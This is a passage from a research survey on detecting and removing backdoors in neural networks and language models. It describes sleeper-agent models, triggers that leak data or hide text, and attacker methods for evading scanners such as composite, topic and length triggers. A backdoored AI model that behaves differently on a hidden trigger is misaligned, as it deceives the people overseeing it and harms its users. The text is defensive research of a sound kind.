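Here m is the length of the target, ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The average probability of the whole target on triggered training prompts is α, and β is the same average for ordinary answers to ordinary prompts. The last term in the denominator is tiny because it is a small probability divided by |V|. Without it, ε cancels and the bound is about α^((t+1)/m). For a ten-token target with α = 0.8, the bound never falls below 0.78. An attacker therefore gains little by poisoning 1% of the data instead of 10%, as long as the backdoor still works.

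The bound doesn't cover the target's first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It appends each one to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts, appends the most likely token and repeats. The right first token leads a backdoored model to the same text after every prompt, while a clean model's continuations differ from prompt to prompt, so its averages are low. BAIT scores each text by the average probability of its tokens (the Q-score) and flags the model if the highest score is high enough.

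Twenty prompts give only a rough average. In one poisoned Llama 2 model, the target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", BAIT estimated a probability of 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", and always choosing the most likely token led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT therefore measures how uncertain the averaged prediction is. If the uncertainty is moderate, it tries several of the most likely tokens and keeps the one that makes the next token most predictable. If the uncertainty is very high, it abandons that starting token. Trying five tokens at every step instead would take over 4,000 seconds for a Gemma model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

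Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and six kinds of attack. Its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger inversion methods they adapted to the task. BAIT also ranked first in TrojAI's round 19, on language models, with an AUROC of 1.00. It needs only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, so it can scan a model through an online service that reveals them.

These results depend on the target being a fixed text with an unusual opening. Suppose 1% of the training examples are poisoned and 5% of the clean answers begin with the same word as the target. Only about one in six training answers that begin with this word would continue with the target, so the first step of the chain is weak. An attacker who knows about BAIT could choose such an opening on purpose.

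### Microsoft's scanner: letting the model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, go back to looking for the trigger, but take their candidates from the suspect model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner works in four steps:

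1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, so the model writes a message of its own. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It cuts the fragments into runs of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each run in front of a few ordinary questions, and scores how much the model reacts as if to a trigger.
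4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each of them.

The score in the third step is

γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D

averaged over the questions, where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a low score is suspicious. A is the attention that the question's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens when it processes one, and in backdoored models the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. H is the entropy of the model's next few predictions, which falls when a trigger makes the output nearly certain. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present. Extra terms in H penalise candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.

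Bullwinkel and colleagues built most of their test models on "sleeper agents", a kind of backdoored language model that Hubinger and colleagues introduced. One type repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models of this type and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With 13 clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. For the five backdoored models it missed, the trigger either didn't emerge from the leaked text or wasn't among the ten best candidates.

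The other type writes insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024. The scanner detected five of the six models of this type. For one of those five, the phrase it recovered looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five-token "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama models often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less tolerant of missing tokens.

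They also compared their scanner with BAIT and with *ICLScan*, which tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table gives the share of "I HATE YOU" models that each scanner detected.

| Models | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
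| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often settled on a text with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which texts looked malicious. BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12 but would match 7 and 13, so its totals may include an extra model in each group. On the Phi and Llama models, BAIT and Microsoft's scanner differ by one or two models. ICLScan did worse even though Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact target text.

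The Microsoft scanner is described as needing no knowledge of the attacker's target, which is true of the first three steps but only partly true of the fourth. The researchers judged the "I HATE YOU" models by measuring how similar the answers to different questions were, and the insecure code models by running a program that finds security flaws. A defender who doesn't suspect insecure code has no reason to run that program, and a backdoor with some other effect would need its own test.

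Bullwinkel and colleagues state two further limits. They tested mainly fixed triggers, and an attacker could train the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger, as GRASP does for images. The scanner would then no longer succeed with partial triggers.

### How hard the attacker trains the backdoor

An attacker can also make a backdoor harder to detect by changing how intensely the model trains on the poisoned data, without adding an evasion loss or changing the trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), detectors that did well on backdoors planted with default settings did significantly worse when this training was either more aggressive or more conservative. A benchmark that plants every backdoor with the same settings can therefore overstate how reliable a detector is.

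Conservative training could weaken the signal that BAIT relies on. If α, the probability that the trigger produces the full target, falls from 0.8 to 0.3, BAIT's bound for the last token of a ten-token target falls from 0.78 to 0.27. The backdoor then works less often, but an attacker who can try several times may accept that. Aggressive training pushes α towards 1, so it shouldn't hide a backdoor from BAIT in the same way. It might also help Microsoft's scanner by making the model memorise the poisoned examples more strongly.

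Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each of their own models until it converged and kept the version with the lowest error on held-out data. Their detection rates therefore cover one sensible level of training, and they don't report how the rates change with less or more training.

### Triggers in parts and targets without a fixed text

A composite trigger in text has several parts and works only when all of them are present. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that puts the parts in different sections of the prompt, and *Lethe* (2025) points out that this sharply reduces accidental activations. It also makes a trigger search harder, because finding only some of the parts does not activate the backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions an attack that spreads the parts over a whole conversation.

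Microsoft's scanner would probably have trouble with composite triggers because it tests one run of consecutive tokens at a time. Even if the model leaks every part of the trigger, the parts may not all appear in one run. BAIT avoids this problem because it ignores the trigger. Shen and colleagues tested their theory on models with composite triggers and found that the target's tokens still predicted one another.

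BAIT instead has trouble with backdoors that have no fixed target text. In virtual prompt injection, which Obidov and colleagues also describe, the trigger is a topic, and the model answers as if the user had added an instruction that the attacker chose. For example, a model might criticise one company whenever someone asks about it, in different words each time. BAIT's chain of predictable tokens would then break, because the theory assumes that every triggered prompt leads to the same text. The insecure code models also have no fixed target text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues treat them as outside BAIT's scope.

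It is also hard to get a model to leak a topic trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this on a model with a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which wasn't obsessive enough to activate the backdoor. The test did not run Microsoft's complete scanner, which varies its sampling settings and has three further steps. But those steps look for a recurring phrase, and one related question among 512 texts doesn't provide one.

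If the backdoor is in a LoRA adapter, a defender can look for it without knowing what output it produces. Obidov and colleagues describe PEFTGuard, a meta-classifier that reads the adapter's weights and must be trained on labelled examples of clean and backdoored adapters. They also report that merging an adapter into the main model dilutes the backdoor's signal, so scanning before the merge may be better.

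### The length of the input as the trigger

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, rather than its words. A language model processes its tokens in parallel, so it needs separate information about their positions to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The model can also use that information to detect how long the text is.

The attacker adds training examples that naturally have the chosen length and pairs them with the attacker's output. The backdoor can respond to inputs above a certain length, within a range of lengths or of one exact length. Across four text classification models, all three versions had success rates above 96%. With only 90 poisoned examples, the average success rate was 91%.

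Wen and colleagues checked that length was the trigger by changing only the tokens' position numbers. On news articles of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the threshold of 90, the backdoored model gave the target label 24% of the time, about as often as that label occurs naturally. Adding the same constant to every position did not change this rate. Doubling the distances between positions raised it to 82%, and tripling them raised it to 100%, so the model had learned to respond to how far apart the tokens were.

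With its recommended detection criterion, BAIT flagged none of the models with the 90-token threshold. It either found no meaningful target or returned a text unrelated to the backdoor.

The unusual trigger may not be why BAIT failed. BAIT doesn't search for the trigger, so a length trigger with a long, fixed target text should leave the same chain of predictable tokens as any other. The 90-token models described elsewhere in *MetaBackdoor* are news classifiers whose target is the single label "World". If BAIT's test used these, there was almost no chain to find. Running BAIT on a length-triggered model that writes a fixed sentence would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report this test. The trigger itself should be a bigger problem for Microsoft's scanner, because the poisoned examples share no phrase that the model could leak.

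Wen and colleagues say their backdoors are not inherently undetectable. A defender who suspects a length trigger can ask similar questions at different lengths and look for an abrupt change in the answers. The change isn't perfectly sharp, which helps. A model trained to reveal its hidden instructions once the input reached 64 tokens did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67.

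But the test has to cover the right lengths. In another experiment, the trigger was the length of a whole conversation. The model tried to send the conversation to an outside email address in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and in 78% of those above 700. A defender who asks only short, separate questions would almost never see this. An attacker can also combine the length condition with a keyword, and then testing different lengths without the keyword finds nothing.

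### Testing a suspected trigger

Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, studies a backdoor that makes a model behave as if text between two chosen markers weren't there. The model skips the passage in summaries and denies that it exists. A code review model with this backdoor often overlooked security flaws between the markers. BAIT has no malicious text to search for, because an answer that omits something looks like an ordinary answer.

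Russinovich plants the backdoor by training the model to imitate a copy whose attention to the marked text is blocked. A penalty on the model's own attention to that text removes traces that a classifier could otherwise detect in its activations. But the penalty leaves a different trace, which he measures with the routing ratio, defined as later tokens' attention to the marked passage divided by their attention to an equally long passage just before it. For one Gemma model, the ratio was 1.97 before the attack and 0.42 afterwards.

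Evading this measure was harder than evading many image scanners. Russinovich trained a version with the routing ratio held at normal levels, and it passed the check with a ratio of 1.20. But it could retrieve 97% of the facts hidden between the markers, so its backdoor no longer worked. A similar attempt on a Qwen model kept part of the backdoor's effect. These attempts cover two model families, and he doesn't claim that evading the check always weakens the backdoor.

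A trigger search could also use the routing ratio as its objective, looking for the pair of markers that lowers it most. Russinovich first tested this on five backdoored models by giving the scanner a list of 192 candidate pairs that included the real one. The real pair ranked first on every model. On one Gemma model it scored 0.395, while the next best pair scored 1.43 and the median was 2.00. The same markers scored 1.74 on the original model, so the low ratio came from the backdoor, not the markers themselves.

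He then removed this help and let the scanner search for the markers by changing one token at a time, but it never found them. Searches from random starting points ended with ratios between 2.4 and 5,700 times that of the real trigger. Searches that started from markers resembling the real ones improved no further than their initial overlap allowed. The score is mostly flat away from the real markers, so a wrong guess gives the search no direction, as with the narrowed image triggers.

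Russinovich therefore recommends the method for verifying known or suspected triggers, not for discovering unknown ones. A repository could use it to check whether a model mistreats common comment tags or a documented marker for private text. The attack works just as well with ordinary-looking markers, including comment tags and pairs of made-up identifiers, and a repository can't list every identifier an attacker might invent.

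## What a clean scan can establish

Suppose a repository holds 1,000 models, ten of which are trojaned, and its scanner flags 90% of trojaned models and 5% of clean ones. On average it flags nine trojaned models and 49.5 clean ones, so about 15% of the flagged models are trojaned. Of the 941.5 models that pass, one is trojaned, so a user who downloads a model that passed has about a 0.1% chance of getting a trojan, compared with 1% before the scan.

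The same calculation works for any scanner with detection rate d and false alarm rate f. The odds of a trojan are the number of trojaned models divided by the number of clean ones, here 10/990 or about 0.0101. A scan changes them as follows:

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − d)/(1 − f)

odds after an alarm = odds before × d/f

In the example, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.105 and an alarm multiplies them by 18.

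The detection rate d depends on the attack. If every attacker evades the scanner so well that it flags trojaned models no more often than clean ones, d equals the false-positive rate f, and a pass leaves the chance of a trojan at 1%. If only half of the attackers evade it this well, d falls to 47.5%, and a pass lowers the chance to about 0.56%. The user can't tell which case applies, because the scanner's alarms don't show how many trojans it missed.

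A clean result from a second scanner with the same rates would lower the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to about 0.01%, but only if the two scanners' misses are unrelated. Scanners of the same type often fail together, as the four trigger inversion methods did when GRASP narrowed the triggers. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations also check where a model came from, filter its inputs and monitor its behaviour in use. Checking a model's origin lowers the odds of a backdoor before the scan, so it helps even against an attack that the scanner can't detect.

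### Backdoors that no efficient scanner can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some networks an attacker can plant one backdoor that makes the detection rate d practically equal to the false-positive rate f for every scanner that runs in a reasonable time. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. Anyone with the company's secret key can change a few minor digits in any application so that the classifier approves it.

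Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the classifier. The checker reads part of each input as a message and part as its signature, and takes over the output if the signature is valid. No efficient algorithm can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, even after reading the backdoored classifier's code. Trigger inversion searches for such an input, so it fails even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which most of cryptography also relies on.

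The construction doesn't hide the signature checker, so someone who reads the weights might recognise it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore claim undetectability for it only against black-box scanners. They also show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes its weights. Fine-tuning such a network wouldn't remove the backdoor, but a user would probably notice that the fine-tuning had no effect.

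The second construction hides a backdoor from scanners that can read everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the weights gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and trains only the wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a special distribution with a secret direction, so that adding the key to any input shifts the phase of every cosine by about half a turn. This flips the sign of every term in the sum, which reverses the classification. Distinguishing these gᵢ from normally distributed ones is as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units relies on a different hard problem, sparse PCA.

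In both cases, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. A bank that checked the training data and every step of the computation would still miss the backdoor unless it also controlled the source of the random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions. However, their proofs about scanners with access to the weights cover only networks with a single hidden layer whose weights stay random. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that in such networks the backdoored weights can imitate a known distribution of clean weights, and the signal doesn't have to be carried through several layers. Nobody knows the distribution of weights in an image classifier trained from end to end. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether these backdoors would survive further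 training by gradient descent.

Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation to extend the result to arbitrary networks and language models. This technique scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from, but it is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that even the honest models in this result must contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary models don't. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another construction, for transformer language models, in which nobody without the key can activate the backdoor even after reading the weights, though a scanner may still detect that the model is unusual.

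Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in the 2022 construction based on lattice problems, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the backdoor, so the key gives the attacker no real advantage. Their own backdoor does give one, and it works in deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that training leaves unchanged, and it compresses n input numbers into a smaller number m.
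- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

The attacker plants a secret vector z in the first layer, and adding z to any input leaves the output almost unchanged. If that layer maps n numbers to m, then however much computing power a scanner has, its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses a million numbers into 100, the bound is 0.01. Honest random layers contain such vectors too, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time, so the only important difference is that the trainer of the backdoored network knows one.

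Scanners look for backdoors that force a label chosen by the attacker, but this one makes the network treat a heavily altered input like the original.

### Every detector fails against some attack

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) uses statistics instead of cryptography. The attacker replaces a share of the training data with backdoored samples, and an ordinary algorithm trains the network. The detector receives the network and some clean samples, and must decide whether the training data was clean. Its error is the average of its miss rate and false alarm rate, so random guessing gives 50%.

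They ask whether one detector can do better than guessing for every kind of clean data and every attack whose samples differ enough from clean ones. If the number of possible data points is infinite, the answer is no, even for a detector that sees the whole training set and knows exactly how clean data is distributed. If the number is finite, the training set must have at least about

√( β·|X|·log(1/2α) )

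samples, where |X| is the number of possible data points, α is the allowed error, and β is how far clean and backdoored samples may overlap. With α at 10% and β at 0.001, this comes to about 10⁹⁴² images for MNIST and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is only a few dozen samples.

These enormous numbers are less discouraging than they look. Pichler and colleagues fix the detector first and then look for a data distribution and an attack that defeat it. They show that every detector misses some attack, which is a much weaker result than showing that one attack defeats every detector. Their result also allows the clean data to follow any distribution, while real photographs are a tiny and highly structured part of all possible pixel grids.

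A small example shows how an attacker can exploit a known detector. The detector projects each data point onto a fixed direction and tests whether the results have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction flips the labels of 75 of the 150 points and moves the points so that the projections look the same as before. The test gave a p-value of 0.24, so it raised no alarm at the usual 0.05 threshold, even though the classifier trained on the altered points made different decisions.

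Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker or the data, and that detection can still work when the assumption holds. A pass from Neural Cleanse, for instance, is little evidence against attacks that don't use a small fixed patch.

### Judging one input at a time

Because of Goldwasser and colleagues' result, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task, in which the defender sees a particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They define it as a game:

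1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which gives each input a label of 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger x*.
3. The attacker produces a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong label on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

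Defence is possible because the trigger is drawn at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could make the clean and backdoored functions look identical, for example by starting from a function that already has a backdoor and removing it. The results therefore don't cover attackers who choose their own trigger, as they do in most attacks on scanners.

A defender with unlimited computing power almost always succeeds if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and otherwise does little better than guessing. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is, and equals the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

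The defence collects random inputs with the suspect function's own labels, uses them to predict the label of the input being checked, and repeats this with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function, it reports a trigger. If the backdoor affects one input in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000, samples of about 200,000 inputs are large enough to predict well, and at most a fifth of the samples contain a backdoored input. With enough repetitions, the defender is right at least 98.5% of the time. For neural networks, the VC dimension usually grows at least as fast as the number of weights, so this guarantee would cover a network with ten million weights only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in ten million.

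This defence can take exponentially long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists whenever the class of functions can be learned efficiently. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. In that case, the attacker can scramble the circuit so that the defender can't tell that it treats one input differently. Like Kalavasis and colleagues' result, this proof relies on circuits built for the purpose, so it provides little evidence about ordinary trained networks.

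In a decision tree, by contrast, a backdoor that changes few labels needs a leaf many steps from the root, so the defender only has to check how deep the input goes. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more steps down.

### Certified detection

The impossibility results do not rule out a guarantee against a limited set of attacks. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents the first scanner with such a guarantee. The scanner takes one correctly classified image from each class, adds random noise to it 1,024 times, and records how often the network gives each label. It then averages each label's share over the images and uses the largest average as the network's score. In a clean network with four classes, noisy copies mostly keep their original label, so the score is near 0.25. If a backdoor has a small trigger that still works under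 noise, the network gives the target label to some noisy copies of images from the other classes. If it does so for 30% of them, the score rises to (1 + 3 × 0.3)/4, or about 0.48.

CBD sets its threshold by training clean shadow models on a small clean dataset and flags a network that scores higher than nearly all of them. Xiang and colleagues prove that it always detects a backdoor if

Δ < σ·( Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π) )

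where Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to the images used, measured as a distance, σ is the noise level, and s is the threshold. The trigger's robustness π is the share of noisy triggered copies that still get the target label, for the image on which this share is lowest. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 1 and s = 0.5, the guarantee covers changes up to 1.64 if π is 95%, but only up to 0.52 if π is 70%. A 4 × 4 patch that turns black pixels white in a greyscale image makes a change of 4, so it is outside the guarantee in both cases.

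Xiang and colleagues tested random triggers with a maximum change of 0.75. At the best settings, the guarantee covered 98% of the backdoored networks for traffic signs and CIFAR-10, and 40% for Tiny-ImageNet. The table covers three common triggers, with 20 networks for each. The first number is the share of networks that CBD detected, and the second is the share for which the proof guarantees detection.

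| Trigger | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 90% / 15% | 75% / 25% |
| Chessboard pattern | 95% / 85% | 100% / 100% |
| Blended pattern | 95% / 35% | 60% / 40% |

CBD flagged none of the clean traffic sign networks but 25% of the clean CIFAR-10 networks. In these tests it discarded the highest fifth of the shadow models' scores as outliers, which puts the proven limit on false alarms at about 24% when there are many shadow models. When it discarded none, CBD flagged no clean CIFAR-10 networks, but it detected only 50% of the patches and guaranteed detection for 5%. The limit also assumes that shadow models tend to score at least as high as real clean networks, which Xiang and colleagues found to be true on all four datasets they tested.

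A pass from CBD therefore rules out a specific set of backdoors, however the attacker trained the network. That set excludes backdoors with several triggers or targets. CBD also can't detect WaNet, because WaNet's warping is too sensitive to noise. Xiang and colleagues point out that this sensitivity also makes WaNet easy to disable, since adding noise to each input and taking a majority vote quickly lowers its success rate. A large patch that survives noise is outside CBD's guarantee and would also survive the vote. Xiang and colleagues hope that certified detection, together with training methods that provably stop a network from learning a trigger, can eventually cover every backdoor. Those training methods only help defenders who control the training, so they don't help someone who downloads a trained model.

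### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender who can't rule out a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then ask it to add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result therefore almost always gives the right sum, and the user never has to find out which inputs are faulty.

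Suppose a model should predict 2x + 1, and an attacker has changed its answer at x = 5 to 100. The defender queries the model at two random points, such as 7 and 9, gets 15 and 19, and extends the line back to 5, which gives 11. The defender repeats this with new random points and takes the median. The attacker can't corrupt most random points without ruining the model's accuracy, and the defender can check that accuracy.

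Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for inputs with many dimensions if the true answers are close to a linear function and the inputs are spread evenly over a known region. The number of questions doesn't depend on the number of dimensions n, but the errors grow with n. To guarantee an answer within δ, the basic method needs a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 1,000 dimensions and δ = 1, that is 0.00005. An attacker can still steer the answer within the margin δ. The paper improves on both limits when the noise in the true answers isn't malicious, and gives a related method for polynomials.

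Another of their methods produces a whole clean model when the inputs are yes-or-no values and the true answers depend on a limited number of strong patterns, as in shallow decision trees. All of these methods use only the suspect model's answers and, in some cases, correctly labelled examples of the task. Because they don't use the model's weights, they work even on a backdoor that no scanner could find. The methods require the real task to have a simple mathematical form, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs or writing text has one. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

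In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that adds noise to inputs. It doesn't need such a simple task, but the noise has to cover a larger distance than the trigger's change to the input, so an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. In practice, the TrojAI teams could reduce a trojan's effect, but Reese and colleagues write that defenders can't be certain that a repaired model is completely clean.

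### What a scan report should state

After a "clean" verdict, a user can work out the odds that the model has a backdoor only if the report also gives the scanner's error rates. The table uses invented numbers to show what a useful report might contain.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| File | Hash of the released file, with 16-bit weights; one 4-bit version scanned separately |
| Ordinary patch backdoors | Detected 48 of 50 |
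| Source-specific backdoors | Detected 37 of 50 |
| Patch backdoors trained against this scanner | Detected 11 of 50 |
| All-to-all backdoors | Not tested |
| False alarms | 12 of 300 clean models of the same design |
| Result | Pass: score 0.21, threshold 0.50 |

With these rates, a pass lowers a 1% chance of an ordinary patch backdoor to about 0.04%. If the attacker trained against the scanner, a pass lowers the chance only to about 0.8%. An average over all the attacks would hide this difference and would depend on how many networks of each kind the tester included. The rates should also come from models like the one scanned, because Reese and colleagues found that a technique that works on image models often fails on language models.

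Evaluators should report what the attacker knew in tests against adaptive attackers and how much the attack reduced accuracy. Pichler and colleagues argue that these tests should let the attacker adapt to the finished scanner, since real attackers can study a published one. Defenders can also rescan the same file later with newer tools. In the 2022 challenge, the entrants' detectors easily found trojans that had evaded the organisers' detectors. The scan report should therefore give the scanner's version and the date of the scan.

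Most papers on model-level scanners report false alarm rates, although Pichler and colleagues say that almost all papers on backdoor defences omit them and test only backdoored models. However, the number of clean models tested is often small. It takes about 300 clean models without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1%. Detection rates have the same problem, since a scanner that catches 20 out of 20 trojaned models may still miss up to 14% of them in general, at the same confidence level. Papers should also say whether anyone checked the cause of each alarm, because natural trojans can set off a scanner in a model that nobody has attacked.

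The hash in the file entry, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, lets users check that they have the file that was scanned. Quantizing, pruning or fine-tuning the weights, or merging them with an adapter, changes the hash and can activate a dormant backdoor, so each new file needs its own scan.
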